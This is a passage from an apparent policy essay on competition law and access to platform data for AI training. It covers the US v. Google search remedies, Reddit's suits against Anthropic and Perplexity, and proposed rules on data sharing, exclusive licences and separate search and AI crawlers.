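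In a June 2024 opinion, the French competition authority described high barriers to entry in generative AI, including the need for large amounts of data. It noted that big digital companies have privileged access to data through their own services, and gave Google's use of YouTube as an example. It also saw a risk in exclusive deals with content owners. In March 2024, it had fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to French publishers. Among other failings, Google had used their articles to train its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, without telling them.

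Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Their main concerns were access to computing power and skilled engineers, and contracts that make it costly for a developer to change cloud providers. They also warned that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. This problem differs from access to platform text because the information flows from the AI developer to the cloud company.

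All three authorities identified ways control of data could harm competition, but none measured how much a particular archive improves a model. The Commission was in a good position to find out, because it had used its legal powers to make the companies answer questions and hand over documents. A similar order could cover the ablations that developers keep private.

### United States v. Google

A US court has examined one kind of platform data in detail, in a case over Google's dominance of web search. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021.

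Data was central to Mehta's explanation of the harm. Default placement brings Google more searches, and Google uses the data from those searches to improve its results. In 13 months Google collected as much user data as Bing would in more than 17 years. One analysis at the trial found that, of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

The 93% figure measures how little the two sets of logs overlap in wording, not how much Bing would gain from Google's logs. "Dishwasher leaking from door" and "dishwasher door leaking" count as different phrases, although a modern search engine can learn about one from the other. Google argued that extra data brings diminishing returns. Mehta concluded that scale still mattered, especially for rare queries, where Klein's experiment with Cliqz also found the largest benefit.

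Mehta held a second trial in spring 2025 to choose remedies, and AI companies featured prominently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked Google in 2024 for access to its search results and that Google had refused. He thought access would give users a better product. His testimony is good evidence that OpenAI wanted Google's data for retrieval, but it does not show that OpenAI needed the data for training.

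Since September 2023, publishers have been able to refuse to let Google train on their text through a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended. At the trial, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed that this refusal did not apply to Google's search division, which could still train AI for Search on the same pages. Publishers could prevent this only by leaving Google's search results altogether.

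According to an internal document, Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens after filtering out publishers who had refused. Fan and colleagues removed only 8% of tokens from educational web pages, compared with half here, though the sets of pages were different. Their ablations showed that removing a large share of tokens does not necessarily cause a large loss of ability.

The government's lawyers also produced evidence that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had raised the idea of training a model with search-ranking data to see how much it improved. Collins did not know of anyone building such a model. That test would have provided some of the most useful evidence on whether Google's search data helps a general language model.

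### What Google has to share

In September 2025 Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google could keep paying for default placement. It also had to sell search results to some competitors for a limited period and share two kinds of data with them.

The first is a one-time snapshot of part of Google's search index, including page addresses, when Google crawled each page, and how likely each page is to be spam. The second is the user data behind two Google systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue uses a huge log of searches and what people did with the results, while RankEmbed learns from search logs and human raters' scores. Mehta left out advertising data and narrowed the government's list to data he thought Google's illegal conduct had helped it obtain.

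Google's ranking model RankEmbed is evidence for both sides of the argument about uniqueness. According to Judge Mehta's decision, it trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models had used, yet it produced better results, particularly for rare queries. Better methods had therefore replaced most of the data. But the rest still came partly from Google's own logs, so a company with no search users could not reproduce the model by copying the method alone.

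To receive the data, a company must meet security and privacy standards, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. A technical committee advises on who qualifies. AI companies can qualify, and the conditions would suit one whose chatbot searches the web. A developer that wanted Google's logs only to improve a coding model would have a much weaker case.

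Mehta discussed AI at length, extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, and let AI companies apply for data, so Radsch is not quite right to criticise the remedies for ignoring how Google's search monopoly helps it in AI. But Radsch has a point about publishers. The government asked for a rule letting publishers refuse AI training without leaving Search, and Mehta did not grant it.

Judge Mehta's ruling against Google is a weak precedent for forcing other platforms to share data. He ordered Google to hand over data because it had gained some of its scale through illegal contracts. Nobody has shown that Reddit got its users' posts by breaking competition law, so a developer that wanted those posts would need a different legal argument, even if the posts were hard to replace.

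Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirements during the appeal. It argued that sharing would put users' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February. The case is a test of Abbott and Marar's view that ordinary competition law can deal with the misuse of data if it occurs. The law did lead to a remedy, but it came almost five years after the lawsuit began, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT by then.

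### European action on publishers' content

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of articles and videos for AI. It is examining whether Google properly pays publishers for using their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and whether publishers can refuse that use without losing search traffic. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models while YouTube's policies stop rival developers from doing the same. The YouTube part is closely related to whether platform data is unique. If YouTube's transcripts have good substitutes, Google's rule does little harm to competitors, although creators could still object to the terms.

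In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already requires Google to offer other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission began setting out how Google must comply, including how to anonymise the data and whether chatbots with search functions can get it. Unlike Mehta's order, this duty applies because of Google's size and position and does not require proof that it broke the law.

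In Britain, the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose rules on the company. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers stay in ordinary search results while keeping their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of AI models beyond Search. This would directly address the choice that Collins described at the American trial.

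### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit has tried to control the use of its posts through contract law. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots copied posts to train Claude after Reddit had asked the company to stop. Anthropic denies the claims. According to PPC Land, Reddit alleges that Anthropic has trained on its data since December 2021, including posts from r/explainlikeimfive and r/WritingPrompts.

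Reddit's complaint against Anthropic attributes Claude's rapid success partly to Reddit's content, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. An ablation could test this, but Reddit may never have to prove it. None of its five claims requires proof that Anthropic could not have used other text.

Reddit's main claim against Anthropic is breach of contract. Reddit says that anyone using the site accepts its user agreement, which forbids scraping for commercial purposes. It also claims trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's belongings, in this case Reddit's servers. California's supreme court held in 2003 that such a claim over a computer system requires some damage or impairment, so the load from Anthropic's bots matters more than the value of the posts. Reddit also claims unjust enrichment, unfair competition and interference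 with its contracts with users, to whom it had made promises about privacy.

Anthropic says Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement because users own the copyright in their posts. It calls the case a "quintessential" copyright claim under other names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect equivalent rights, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court on that basis.

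Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's scraping case against Anthropic back to state court in March 2026. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, copyright law overrides a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of work copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to those in copyright. Thompson found that copyright probably covered Reddit's content, but that each claim had an extra element, such as a broken contract or interference with servers, so copyright law did not override it. For the claim about users, the extra element was privacy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

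The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but Rijo points out that this rested on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Federal courts must also send a case back to state court if they have any doubt that it belongs with them, so Anthropic had to show that this one did.

Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the case, again arguing that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

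Anthropic has precedent on its side. In 2024 another federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of public posts that belonged to its users, which conflicted with copyright law.

A win for Reddit could give platforms stronger control over text than copyright does. Copyright does not protect facts, but a contract can forbid collecting a post even if the developer wants only its facts. In a post about a rare dishwasher fault, the facts are probably the hardest part to replace. Developers can also answer copyright claims by arguing that training is fair use, but fair use is not a defence to breach of contract.

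Contracts have a weakness too, because they usually bind only those who agree to them. A developer that got old Reddit threads from a public research corpus and never visited the site would be much harder to sue for breach of contract.

### Scraping through search results

In its suit against Perplexity and several scraping companies, Reddit says that the scrapers avoided its defences by collecting its posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them, SerpApi. To check, Reddit made a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. It says the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

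This is evidence that a determined developer can get a platform's data even when the platform blocks direct access, as long as a search engine still has access. It concerns retrieval more than training, since Perplexity's product answers questions using recent pages.

The legal claim is that the scrapers bypassed technical protections, which American copyright law forbids. In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the case to continue. He dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law overrides them, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026). Thompson had let Reddit keep both of these claims, among others, against Anthropic. One difference is that Reddit accuses Anthropic of visiting Reddit's own site in breach of its terms.

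Google had less success with a similar argument in its own suit against SerpApi. According to Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss*, the court questioned whether Google could use the law to protect search results made largely from public facts and other people's material. Reddit may face the same difficulty later, because Engelmayer decided only that its allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed.

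### Who gains when access closes

Closing access to a platform's text most obviously benefits the platform's owner, because a paid licence is worth little if anyone can take the text for free. But it also helps developers who copied the text earlier. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all done this with some text, although a court could still make any of them pay for it.

Wealthy companies also benefit. Suppose ten platforms each charge $60 million a year, the reported price of Google's licence from Reddit. The total of $600 million would be about 1% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2024. Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI start-ups, had raised a total of $553 million by March 2024, according to figures cited by Abbott and Marar. They present such fundraising as proof that newcomers can afford to enter, but it would not have covered one year of these licences. Mistral would not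 need all ten licences if the platforms' data were good substitutes for one another.

Google also has an advantage in collecting data because a website that blocks its main crawler disappears from the results of the largest search engine, whereas a website can block OpenAI's crawler without losing search traffic. This advantage grows as more sites block other companies' crawlers.

Restrictions on platform data affect academic researchers and open projects more than their budgets alone would suggest. Dolma's Reddit text came from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts, and ends in March 2023. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access that spring and later let it serve only the site's moderators. X ended free access for researchers the same year. European copyright law lets research organisations analyse text for scientific purposes even if a contract forbids it, but they must already have lawful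 access, so the exception doesn't give them access to data behind a log-in.

An ordinary licence for platform text would force a project like Olmo to give up its openness, even if it had the money to pay. The Allen Institute publishes its training data so that others can check and reuse it, whereas a platform that sells text has to stop buyers from passing it on. If platform text is unique, open models will fall behind on what can be learned from it. If it is substitutable, the main loss is to science, because researchers will be less able to study what the leading models have learned from.

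Late entrants have more options. They can start from an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi, or buy expert answers and rewrite public pages. These methods may be enough for general ability or a specialised product, but they are less useful to an entrant whose product depends on what people wrote last week.

### Making owners share

Some scholars have proposed making platforms share data with rivals. Abbott and Marar object that this would discourage companies from creating and improving platforms. The objection is strong for a company whose main product is data, such as one that pays experts to write training examples. It is weaker for Reddit, which makes most of its money from advertising and would have good reason to run its forums even if it earned nothing from their data.

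Compulsory sharing would do little for competition if platform text is substitutable, and a regulator would still have to supervise it. If the text is unique, the benefits could be large, but a single copy would soon be out of date, so the regulator would need to require a continuing feed and set its price. For Reddit, that price could be anywhere from a few cents per million tokens, which would cover delivery, to the hundreds of dollars per million that Google may be paying for new posts.

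The case for sharing search logs is stronger than the case for sharing forum posts, at least when the recipient is a small search engine. A company building a general language model would probably gain less.

### Limiting exclusive licences

A ban on exclusive licences could stop one rich developer from buying an archive to keep it from everyone else if the data is unique, and would do little harm if the data is substitutable. Regulators could also wait and use existing competition law against a harmful deal, as Abbott and Marar recommend, although that can take a long time, as it did in the Google case.

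A ban on exclusive data deals would change very little at present, because such deals are rare. It would not affect X, which keeps its posts for its owner's models and licenses them to no one. An AI developer could also get around the ban by buying a platform, so regulators would have to watch mergers too. Nor would the ban help a start-up that can't afford a non-exclusive licence. A rule against charging small developers more than large ones for the same data might help newcomers more, but platforms could respond by raising the price for everyone.

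### Separating search and AI crawlers

Requiring Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI, or to offer an equivalent setting, would let publishers refuse AI use while staying in search results. Google would then have to bargain for text on much the same terms as OpenAI or Anthropic. It might respond by paying publishers sums that smaller developers could not match, but its dominance in search would no longer be enough to get the text.

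The rule would give an individual publisher less bargaining power than it might expect if its text has good substitutes. If 20 sites explain how to stop a dishwasher leaking and one refuses, Google can use the other 19 and the site that refused gets nothing. It would gain only if most of the sites refused together, and competition law often restricts such agreements. A site with the only reliable explanation could ask for a substantial price.

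If platform and publisher text is unique, the rule would also make some of Google's AI products worse, at least until it signed licences. This would reduce Google's advantage over rivals without giving them more data. Consumers might still benefit if publishers earned enough to keep writing. If the text is substitutable for training, the rule would do little harm to Google's models and would mainly affect AI Overviews, which need current pages to answer current questions. A rule could therefore treat training and retrieval separately, as Reddit already does in negotiations, so that a publisher could license one use and refuse the other.
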